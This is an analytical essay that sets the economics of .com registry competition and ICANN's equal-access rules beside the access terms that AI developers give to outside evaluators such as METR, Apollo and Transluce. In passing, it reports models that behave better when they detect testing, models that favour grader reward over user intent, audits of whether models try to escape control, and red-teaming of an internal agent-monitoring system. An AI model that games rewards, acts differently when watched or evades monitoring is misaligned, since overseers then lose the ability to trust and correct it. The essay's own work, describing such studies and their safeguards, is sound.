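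The market was also growing fast. NSI's database held a little over five million registrations in mid-1999. By February 2008 there were almost 100 million in the main non-country domains, 74 percent of them in .com. Most of a registry's costs are fixed, so growth on that scale lowers the cost of maintaining each name. A competent regulator might therefore have lowered the old $35 fee without admitting any competitors.

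Registrars also sold a somewhat different product from NSI's. Many bundled domain names with web hosting, email and site design, and some may have sold the name cheaply to win customers for those other services. A fall in the price of names may therefore overstate how much customers saved.

ICANN was also judging its own policy. It sent its figures with a request that the Commerce Department approve a new contract that would let VeriSign keep its retail business, and a healthy market was central to its case. ICANN told the department that it had received no substantial complaints of discrimination and knew of no evidence that the firewall had leaked, which is weaker evidence than an inspection would have provided. It estimated the average price without giving a method. The market shares are more trustworthy because later registry reports confirm their direction.

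ICANN later estimated that competition had cut registration fees by 80 percent and was saving registrants more than $1 billion a year. CRA International repeats the estimate without showing how ICANN reached it, and the percentage is hard to reconcile with the known prices. Taking 80 percent off NSI's old annual price of $35 leaves $7, of which the registry would have taken $6 or more. A fall from $70 to $14 is exactly 80 percent, so ICANN may have compared the old price for two years with a new price for one. Or it may have started from the $50 annual fee that applied before 1998. The figures from 2001 support a smaller claim, that the average annual price at competing registrars was at least 57 percent below NSI's old price.

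### The wholesale price since 2000

The wholesale price has had a different history. It fell once, at the beginning, and every change since has been a rise.

| From | Wholesale fee for one year of a .com name |
|---|---|
| April 1999 | $9.00 |
| January 2000 | $6.00 |
| October 2007 | $6.42 |
| October 2008 | $6.86 |
| 2012 (frozen) | $7.85 |
| September 2024 | $10.26 |
| November 2026 | $10.97 |

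Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Center anticipated this when they reviewed the draft contracts in 1999. They called the pricing clause a "one-way ratchet" because NSI could ask for a higher fee if new policies or laws raised its costs, but did not have to lower the fee if costs fell. They expected the average cost of a registration to fall as the number of names grew.

Later contracts replaced that clause with fixed annual percentages. The Commerce Department froze the fee at $7.85 in 2012 and lifted the freeze in 2018. Under the present rule, as ICANN and Verisign described it when they proposed adding it to their own contract, the fee may rise by up to 7 percent in each of the last four years of every six-year period. The fee was $10.26 when the first period ended, according to Polora's *Who gets paid every time someone renews a .com address?* (2026). Four 7 percent increases from $7.85,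 each rounded down to the cent, give that figure, so Verisign had raised the fee by the maximum every time. It did so again at its next opportunity, raising the fee to $10.97 in November 2026.

US consumer prices have risen at least as much as the fee since January 2000, so the fee is no higher in real terms. But Verisign's cost per name is now well below the fee. For the first quarter of 2026, Verisign (2026) reported operating income of $294 million on revenue of $429 million, which leaves costs of $135 million. It had 176.1 million .com and .net names on its books, so its costs come to roughly $3 per name per year.

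In 2005 Verisign signed a new contract for .net after ICANN had put that registry out to tender. According to CRA International, the new price cap was $3.50, when the cap for .com was $6. CRA International doesn't say that the tender caused the difference, but that seems the most likely explanation, because Verisign did not have to compete for .com.

Many .com customers drew the same conclusion when ICANN asked for comments on the price rises in early 2020. Weinstein (2020), in *Staff Report of Public Comment Proceeding*, counted 9,043 submissions. About 95 percent of them discussed the price, and nearly all of those opposed the rises. Many of the comments were based on templates from campaigns by registrars and domain investors. TurnCommerce wrote that every tender for a registry contract had led to lower prices, and that the registrar Tucows had said it could run .com for under $3 a name.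 Tucows had an interest in saying so, but its figure is close to what Verisign's accounts now imply.

ICANN let Verisign raise its .com prices, stating that it was not a price regulator and had long deferred to the US government on .com fees (ICANN, 2020). It also criticised the registrars, noting that GoDaddy had raised its own renewal price by 20 percent while the wholesale fee was frozen (Murphy, 2020, *ICANN grants Verisign its price increases, of course*). One of Murphy's readers replied, rightly it seems, that customers can leave GoDaddy but not Verisign.

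The same reader listed retail prices very close to the wholesale fee of $7.85. Cloudflare was charging $8.03, which he described as its cost. This nearly matches the first row of the worked example. Yet GoDaddy charged $17.99 for a renewal, according to a comment that Weinstein quotes from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, and still had more than 52 million .com names under management. In the example every buyer finds the cheapest seller, but in practice millions of customers didn't take the low price that competition made available.

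### What could replace price as a measure in AI evaluation

Neither economic study gives much support for separating evaluators from AI developers. In both, the case for separation is strongest where a firm has market power and works under a price cap. OpenAI and Anthropic set their own prices. A developer gains from a favourable verdict rather than a retail margin, because it can then release its model on schedule and tell customers that outsiders have checked it. The argument for independent evaluation has to rest on that conflict of interest.

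One part of the economics does carry over to AI evaluation. An integrated monopolist can obey a price cap and take its profit through a price the cap doesn't cover. A developer legally required to admit outside evaluators could likewise comply and still get the verdict it wanted, by choosing a lenient evaluator, allowing a week for work that needs a month, or declaring the most dangerous uses out of scope. A law that required access but left those terms to the developer would have the same weakness as a wholesale price cap with no rule of equal access.

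Competition is much less likely to help among evaluators than among registrars. Registrars competed for buyers who wanted low prices, so competition lowered prices. Evaluators hired by developers would compete for clients who want favorable reports, so ninety of them might be more lenient than three. ICANN could reasonably cite the number of registrars in 2001 as a sign of success, but the number of evaluators, or how they share the work, would be almost no evidence of whether anyone was finding dangerous flaws.

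Price was also an unusually convenient measure because anyone could look it up, a lower price was nearly always better for the buyer, and everyone knew the starting price. Evaluation has no single measure like that. The best substitutes are probably the faults that outsiders find, the claims that developers correct, and the releases that change as a result.

The most useful measure is the number of serious faults that outside evaluators find and the in-house team missed. A low number is ambiguous, since the model may be sound or the evaluators may be poor. One way to check is to give the evaluators a test model with known flaws planted in it and see what share they find.

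Another check borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches. Suppose the in-house team finds 20 faults, the outsiders find 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The outsiders found half of the faults that the in-house team found. If they also found about half of all faults, there are about 30 in total. The two teams together have found 25, so about five remain undiscovered.

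The estimate depends on the two teams searching independently. Suppose the outsiders had to use the in-house team's tools, and 14 of their 15 faults were already on the in-house list. The same arithmetic (20 × 15 ÷ 14) now gives a total of about 21, which is how many different faults the teams have found. No faults seem to be left, but the model is the same as before and has more undiscovered faults than in the first case. Developers who want credit for outside testing therefore have a reason to let the outsiders use their own methods.

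Developers publish claims about their models, such as the results of a safety test or the reasons for thinking a risk is low. An evaluator can check a sample of these claims and count how many the developer has to correct or withdraw. METR did this general kind of work in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. The count is of little use unless readers can compare the text before and after the check. Counting corrections also gives developers a reason to write claims too vague to be wrong, so the evaluator should report how many claims were specific enough to test.

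**Releases changed** is the measure that comes nearest to price, because it records whether the public received something different. Delays, added safeguards and cancelled launches would all count. It is hard to know what a developer would have done without the testing, but the developer could make this easier to judge by lodging a dated release plan with a third party before testing began, so that others could later compare the plan with the release.

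More changes are not always better, though, because holding back a harmless model is a mistake that still adds to the number of changes. The record should therefore include what happened afterwards, especially serious faults found after release that the evaluator had a fair chance to catch. Unnecessary restrictions are harder to count, because nobody sees the harm a restriction may have prevented.

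Someone with no stake in the results should keep these figures. Evaluators would want the number of faults found to look high and developers would want it to look low, just as ICANN had a reason to present its registrar market as a success. Complaints would be an even poorer guide than they were in 2001, because registrars knew when NSI's system had failed them, whereas people whom a hidden flaw might harm cannot know that a developer refused the test that would have found it.

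The measures also need a baseline. Anyone can work out how far prices fell because the $70 price was public before the first competitor sold a name. Developers could provide a similar baseline by publishing the serious faults in models already on sale that were discovered only after release, since the existing tests missed them.

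## Equal access to the registry and to the model

NSI could be specific in its six-monthly certificates of equal access because every registrar needed the same few things and requested them in the same format. Evaluators of an AI model need different things depending on what they want to find out, so "the same access" is much harder to define for them.

### One sale through the Shared Registration System

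NSI published the registrars' protocol in May 2000. *NSI Registry Registrar Protocol (RRP) Version 1.1.0*, by Hollenbeck and Srivastava of NSI's registry, defines ten commands that a registrar such as register.com could send to the registry as short lines of text.

Register.com's computer opens an encrypted connection to the registry, and each side presents a digital certificate from a commercial authority to prove its identity. Register.com then logs in with the SESSION command, giving a user name and password. If it gets them wrong twice, the registry should disconnect it. The registry also refuses new connections once a set number are open.

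Next, register.com sends CHECK with the name the baker wants, and the registry reports whether it is available. CHECK doesn't reserve the name, so another registrar can take it a second later.

To register the name, register.com sends the registry an ADD command with the number of years and, if the baker has them, up to 13 name servers. The registry records register.com as the name's registrar and returns the expiry date. The command either succeeds completely or changes nothing. If the reply gets lost, register.com can send the same command again without buying the name twice.

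None of the ten commands handles payment. The registrar's licence from NSI set the price, and NSI charged for renewals and transfers as well as new names.

Suppose the baker later moves to Melbourne IT. Melbourne IT sends TRANSFER, and the registry tells register.com about the request by another channel, such as email. Register.com should then approve or reject the request. If it does neither within a fixed time, the registry may apply a default answer. The protocol leaves register.com's reasons for refusal up to "business policies".

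That procedure was the same for every registrar, but it did not affect them equally. NSI's retail arm began with nearly all the customers, so at first it was nearly always the registrar with the right to refuse.

The protocol also let only a name's current registrar see its full record, change its name servers, renew it or cancel it. A careless registrar could therefore harm its own customers but had little power over other registrars' customers, so it was fairly safe to admit many registrars on identical terms.

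According to ICANN's *Shared Registry System Technical Requirements for Registrars* (1999), NSI supplied registrars with software for one type of computer, but a registrar could write its own from the specification and run it on any machine. The 2001 agreement for VeriSign's registry included the whole protocol and a policy on updates (ICANN, 2001). A newer protocol has since replaced it, and registrars now send Verisign more than 100 million transactions on a typical day.

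### What the registry certified

ICANN's *Registry Agreement* with NSI required equivalent access for all licensed registrars, "including NSI acting as registrar", and a certificate based on objective criteria. Jain (2004), in *ICANN/Registry Agreement*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, reproduced the form that VeriSign used after it bought NSI. In substance, VeriSign certified that:

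1. All registrars connect through the same maximum number of internet addresses and identify themselves in the same way.
2. All can get the current software, and updates reach them on the same schedule.
3. All have the same access to support staff by telephone, email and website.
4. All have the same access to the registry's help with disputes and technical problems.
5. All can download the same kinds of data to reconcile their records with the registry's.
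6. All can manage their accounts with the same tool.
7. The system contains nothing that gives any registrar different functions, priority or speed.
8. VeriSign has told its staff not to favour any registrar.
9. The person signing has taken reasonable steps to verify all this.

Outsiders could check in large part whether the registry gave registrars equal access. A registrar knew how many connections it could open, when its software updates arrived and how long the support line took to answer, and it could compare these with another registrar's experience. Two registrars could also send the same command at the same time and compare the replies. The registry had to run a free public lookup that showed each name's registrar and the date of the last change, so rivals could have noticed if VeriSign's own registrar kept winning names that several companies wanted.

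The statements about software priorities and instructions to staff were harder to test. Rivals could time their own commands but not those of VeriSign's retail arm, and they couldn't attend its staff meetings. The registry was also certifying its own conduct, and the signer had to take only "reasonable steps" to make sure the certificate was true.

Global Name Registry drafted a fuller certificate than VeriSign's when it proposed to run .org. The certificate also stated that no registrar had received special prices or promotions, and that the registry had treated all registrars identically during the "landrush", the initial scramble for names. It extended the instruction against favouritism to directors, shareholders and contractors. VeriSign's certificate didn't mention prices, although the contract dealt with them elsewhere.

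### How equal terms could still be unfair

Expired names put the equal connection limit under the most strain. When the registry deletes a valuable name that its owner has not renewed, the registrar whose ADD command arrives first after the deletion gets it. Registrars that want the name therefore send ADD repeatedly around that time, and one with twice as many connections gets roughly twice as many attempts.

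In its certificate, VeriSign promised each registrar the same maximum number of connections, but one company can own several registrars. Suppose the limit is ten connections per registrar, nine companies own one registrar each, and a tenth company owns five. The tenth company would have 50 of the 140 connections, or 36 percent, instead of an equal share of 10 percent, and every statement in the certificate could still be true. Companies that specialised in expired names later collected accreditations to get more connections.

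VeriSign's Site Finder service caused a different dispute. In September 2003 VeriSign began sending people who looked up unregistered .com and .net names to its own search page. It suspended the service the next month, after ICANN demanded that it stop. Jain posted the certificate to ask whether Site Finder gave one company better access to the registry's resources than others had.

The certificate, as worded, probably did not prohibit Site Finder. It covered how registrars were treated relative to one another, and Site Finder did not give any registrar a faster connection or better support. VeriSign was using the registry directly for a business that nobody else could enter, and the certificate set no limit on that. An AI developer could comply with a similarly worded rule by treating all outside evaluators alike while keeping the most revealing evidence for its own staff. The rule has to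 compare outside evaluators with the in-house evaluation team as well, just as the 1999 agreement included "NSI acting as registrar".

### Levels of access to a model

An evaluator with query-only access sends the model requests and reads the answers, as a customer would. This is enough to test how the product behaves and whether a determined user can get past its safeguards. It measures dangerous knowledge poorly, because a model may refuse to explain how to make a toxin whether or not it has the information.

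A developer can give the evaluator a version of the model without safeguards, meaning one that rarely refuses requests and has no filters around it. The evaluator can then measure what the model can do, and therefore what someone could do with it after stealing it or getting past the safeguards.

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often withhold the raw text from customers. An evaluator who can read it may see that a model cheated on a task or suspected it was being tested. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR was studying the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against the companies' intentions, and an agent's final output might not reveal its reasons.

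**Fine-tuning** the model, or training it further, can bring out abilities that no prompt reveals. It also lets the evaluator test how easily someone else could train the safeguards away. That danger is greatest when anyone can download the weights. Before OpenAI released its downloadable gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. METR reviewed OpenAI's methodology and published a summary that October.

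Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out which concepts it is using. They might find that a model has recognised a test even when its reasoning text doesn't mention it. Versions of the model saved during training also help by showing when a behaviour began. Apollo Research reports that, in its joint work with OpenAI, models increasingly favoured what a grader would reward over what users ask for as reinforcement learning, a kind of training, went on. An evaluator with only the finished model could not have traced that change.

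METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a February 2026 Anthropic report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the report's public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access let METR judge Anthropic's reasoning as well as its conclusions. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring and securing its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

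The case for the deeper levels has grown stronger as companies use their models internally for longer before releasing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise during this internal use, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Testing is also harder because a model may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested.

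Apollo cites the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo would gain from a rule requiring developers to give evaluators access, but its argument about timing holds regardless.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further than any of OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators. METR's team of six has company hardware and office space and can use internal tools and systems about as fully as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report. NSI's contract made a similar comparison, between outside registrars and NSI's own registrar. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions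 of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR had already tried out deep access at Anthropic in a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

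Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers learned METR's conclusions but could not check much of the evidence.

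OpenAI's arrangements are narrower, and each has its own terms. In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms the company later agreed with its four assessors.

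| Evaluator and developer | Scope | What the evaluator may publish | What the developer may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with wide use of internal tools | Its results, without a company veto | Certain sensitive information |
| Others at Anthropic, including SecureBio and Accenture | Less access than METR | More limited rights than METR | Not published in comparable detail |
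| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to escape control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with an account of what it could not assess | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitors | Its own findings | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |
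| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds | The same |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An engineer's warning could therefore guide Apollo's investigation but never appear in its report.

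Transluce has access to raw reasoning text, safety documents and many transcripts of earlier tests. It can ask for more, and it will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted report. But the public will not learn what Transluce finds in models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, these are the models the public has most reason to ask about.

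OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without having been approved by OpenAI in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

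OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce's statement that its access was not comparable to an employee's removed most of the doubt.

Limited access may still be enough for a narrow question. Transluce can probably judge the quality of a set of tests without reading staff messages. Apollo has a harder job because it will assess, among other claims, whether models have not tried to subvert control during internal use. Evidence against that claim could be anywhere in the company, including in a conversation between engineers who noticed something odd.

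### The European code of practice

The European Union has made some progress towards a common minimum. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The code's safety chapter covers models capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning serious harm on a large scale.

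Before release, signatories must get qualified outside evaluators to test such a model, in addition to testing it themselves. The code does not require outside testing if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the developer has searched properly and failed to find a qualified evaluator. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning text, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

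The after-release list covers the first three levels of access but not fine-tuning, internal documents or conversations with staff. The developer chooses the evaluators, using criteria it must publish, and may set different criteria and security measures for each kind of access. The code therefore sets a minimum but does not require equal treatment. Its weak point is the word "adequate", which lets the developer judge first how many evaluators are enough.

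### Identical access or a minimum standard

Giving every evaluator the same access to a model would be riskier than giving every registrar the same access to the registry. A registrar could change only its own customers' records. An evaluator with a model's weights could leak the entire model, and one that knew the flaws in a company's monitoring could tell an attacker how to evade it.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of evaluators. Suppose each evaluator with deep access has a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in any year, and leaks are independent. With four evaluators, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent. With forty, it is about 55 percent. A developer that had to treat all forty alike would have good reason to let them only query the model, because a leak would then do little harm. The evaluators would have equal access, but not enough to answer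 most serious questions.

A minimum standard avoids this by tying access to the claim being checked. An evaluator testing what a model can do would get a version without safeguards, while one checking whether the company's models had misbehaved internally would get the relevant records and a chance to question staff. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has written AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI.

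Minimums should cover publication too. AEF-1 requires evaluators to have a policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes security holes that attackers could soon exploit, which Transluce reports to the developer in advance, from most flaws in a model's behaviour. This seems better than giving the developer time to fix every finding before publication. A method for defeating a model's protection against weapons questions should stay private until the developer has blocked it, but publishing the finding that a model flatters its users carries less risk.

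A developer could reward a lenient evaluator with better access the following year and quietly reduce a critic's. If all evaluators in a tier had to get the same access, the developer would have to move an evaluator to another tier to do this, and the move would be visible. But a developer that defines its own tiers could put a single organisation in the top one, where the rule would have no effect. METR is nearly in that position at Anthropic, though there is no sign that Anthropic arranged things this way to avoid comparison.

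For evaluators, the minimum standard matters more than equal treatment. Registrars competed for customers and expired names, so a small advantage for one was a loss for the rest. Evaluators mostly don't compete in this way. If METR gets better access than Apollo, Apollo can still find whatever its own access allows. Apollo fails when its access is too shallow for the question it has to answer, whether or not METR's is equally shallow. Equal treatment is still worth having as a guard against favouritism, provided someone other than the developer defines the access tiers.

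### A draft certificate

A certificate for AI developers, modelled on VeriSign's, could read as follows. A named officer would sign it every six months.

1. Every outside evaluator had at least the minimum access for the claims it examined.
2. Evaluators in the same tier had the same models, query limits, computing power and technical support.
3. Evaluators received new model versions and tools when the in-house evaluation team did, apart from the exceptions listed in the annex.
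4. Evaluators could run their own tests with their own software.
5. We did not use any system that recognised evaluators' requests and changed the model's answers, speed or safeguards.
6. Evaluators could question the staff responsible for the work under examination, apart from the refusals listed in the annex.
7. We did not reduce anyone's access because of an unfavourable finding.
8. The annex lists every request for access, every redaction and every delay to publication, with our decision and the reason for it.
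9. Every evaluator has read this certificate, and the annex includes their objections in full.

The list of requests and refusals would be practical, since Transluce already plans to publish one. The evaluators' objections would correct the main weakness of VeriSign's certificate, which gave only the registry's account. If their contracts let them talk to one another, evaluators could check whether they were treated equally by comparing their limits and dates, much as registrars could. They could also run the same test and compare results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

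Equal access with the in-house team is harder to verify. A registrar could read the protocol and know every command, but an evaluator may not know that the in-house team has a more revealing test or a newer version of the model. Someone with METR's level of access at Anthropic could check this, so a promise of equal access is most credible where at least one outsider already has access close to an employee's.

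VeriSign could verify its statement by inspecting its software to see whether it favoured a registrar. Even if a developer truthfully certifies that it built nothing to detect evaluators, the model may still detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Evaluators need the model's reasoning text, and probably its internals, to find this out, so a minimum standard for testing how a model behaves when nobody is checking should include access to both.

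## What the wholesale firm knows and what outsiders can learn

NSI's 1999 contract with ICANN required the registry to serve outside registrars on the same terms as NSI's own registrar, and to keep that registrar from learning anything the others couldn't.

### The barrier inside NSI

A registry learns a lot about registrars' businesses by serving them. NSI's registry saw which names register.com checked and when its customers' names expired. It could also count the names register.com sold and see which customers were leaving. NSI's retail arm could have used all of this, for instance by approaching register.com's customers just before their names expired.

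A short clause in ICANN's agreement with NSI required NSI to provide equivalent access and to ensure that the registry's "revenues and assets" did not help NSI's retail arm to the detriment of other registrars. An appendix set out the methods. In its April 2001 letter to the Commerce Department, ICANN described the result as an operational firewall, under which the registry could not pass information to the retail business unless competing registrars had equal access to it. The registry had its own staff and a conflict-of-interest plan, and certificates recorded that employees had completed training.

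Rivals would have had trouble detecting a leak. If NSI's retail arm had used the registry's expiry dates, register.com would have noticed only that some customers didn't renew, which happens to every registrar. The lack of complaints that ICANN reported was therefore weak evidence that nothing had leaked. The Commerce Department added a yearly independent audit in 2001. An auditor can check things rivals can't see, such as who has logged in to the registry's systems and which employees have moved between the two businesses.

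ICANN's letter also shows that the contract's drafters included a reward for selling one of the two businesses partly because they thought the firewall and the equal access rule might not be enough.

### Why a developer needs the opposite duty

NSI could comply with the barrier by keeping quiet. If the registry told nobody how many names register.com had sold, no other registrar knew more than the rest, and competition didn't suffer.

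The same rule would do harm inside an AI company. It would forbid the staff who train a model from telling the in-house evaluation team anything that outside evaluators couldn't also learn. A developer could comply by telling neither group how it had trained the model, which would make both worse at finding flaws. A useful rule would instead require the developer to tell outside evaluators more.

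Outsiders also needed to know much less about a registry. Under ICANN's agreement, NSI's public lookup had to show only five items for each name: the name, its ending, its name servers, its registrar and the date of the last change. NSI also had to let third parties copy the zone files in bulk, and to deposit copies of all its registry data with an escrow agent, a neutral firm that would hold them in case another company took over. Anyone could check NSI's account of which registrar was responsible for a name by looking it up.

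No lookup of that kind exists for an AI model. The developer knows what data and methods went into the model, which other versions exist and what its own tests found. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it that autumn. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. According to METR, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had also relied on evidence outsiders couldn't inspect, including private tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used the models.

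Outsiders may not know which models exist. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. The argument fails once the unreleased models are included. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which matters because a model can help with research from that day on, even if the company never sells it.

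### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic is the best available example of what an outsider can learn from inside a developer and how much of it the outsider can pass on. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI doing part of the research. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that until then most details about the technology and its risks had come from the AI companies themselves.

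METR's staff worked from records and interviews. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they did not test the unreleased models or ask to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, which someone can state clearly and grade. METR was very uncertain about the figure and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

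The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many tests. Bot Mutiny reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or statistical assumptions. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this could be because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or because Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. The tests are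 also becoming too easy for the newest models, which makes further progress harder to measure.

A careful reader of the public evidence could therefore settle on a figure well below two. METR settled on two partly because of evidence it could not publish. The redactions covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what they hid.

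Readers have even less evidence about the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was now the main cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted report.

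METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, but it would have let other researchers debate the interpretations, as they can with the AECI figures.

Other factors limited what METR could learn or might discourage it from criticising Anthropic. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there was nothing to redact, and the public learned of the gap only because METR disclosed it. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. It acknowledged that criticising redactions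 could affect its future access to companies.

### What an outsider could work out from the public version

Cotra used the published figures to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast as before for the overall rate of progress to double. On assumptions she considers reasonable, it would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens that range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

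Better methods come from researchers' work and from the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of the amount of work. To get two to three times the progress from the same experiments, Anthropic would need four to nine times the work (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to around ten times because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

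In informal polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. This agrees surprisingly well with Cotra's figure, but it isn't strong confirmation, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra calls her number very uncertain. Her number also depends on the assumption that work and experiments matter equally. If researchers' work counted for only a third, progress would rise with the cube root of that work, and the range of four to nine would become eight to 27. The redacted evidence on bottlenecks might have helped to choose between these ranges, since it could have shown how often researchers with good ideas were waiting for computing power.

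### Two versions of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had said about automated research in its August risk report. METR could compare the public version with a private one, and the two gave noticeably different impressions.

The public version described the effect of AI on Anthropic's research as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

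The public sentence may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than two. But two is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was safely below the threshold, while the company thought it might have crossed it.

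In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic on the most important point, that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

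An evaluator who checked published claims one at a time would probably have missed this problem. With only the public version, the evaluator could have asked whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was correct, and Anthropic could have answered honestly that its central estimate was about 1.97. METR saw what was missing because it had the company's internal account of the same evidence, which expressed more doubt. Evaluators should therefore ask for the internal draft behind any published safety claim, as METR did.

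METR reviewed another section of the August report in October, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions during its review. In November Anthropic could redact but not veto, and it redacted heavily. The subjects of the two reviews probably explain the difference in redactions better than the contract terms do, because competitors could learn much more about building a better model from measurements of research progress than from a judgement about whether a model might misbehave. The October review was also lighter, based only on Anthropic's internal report.

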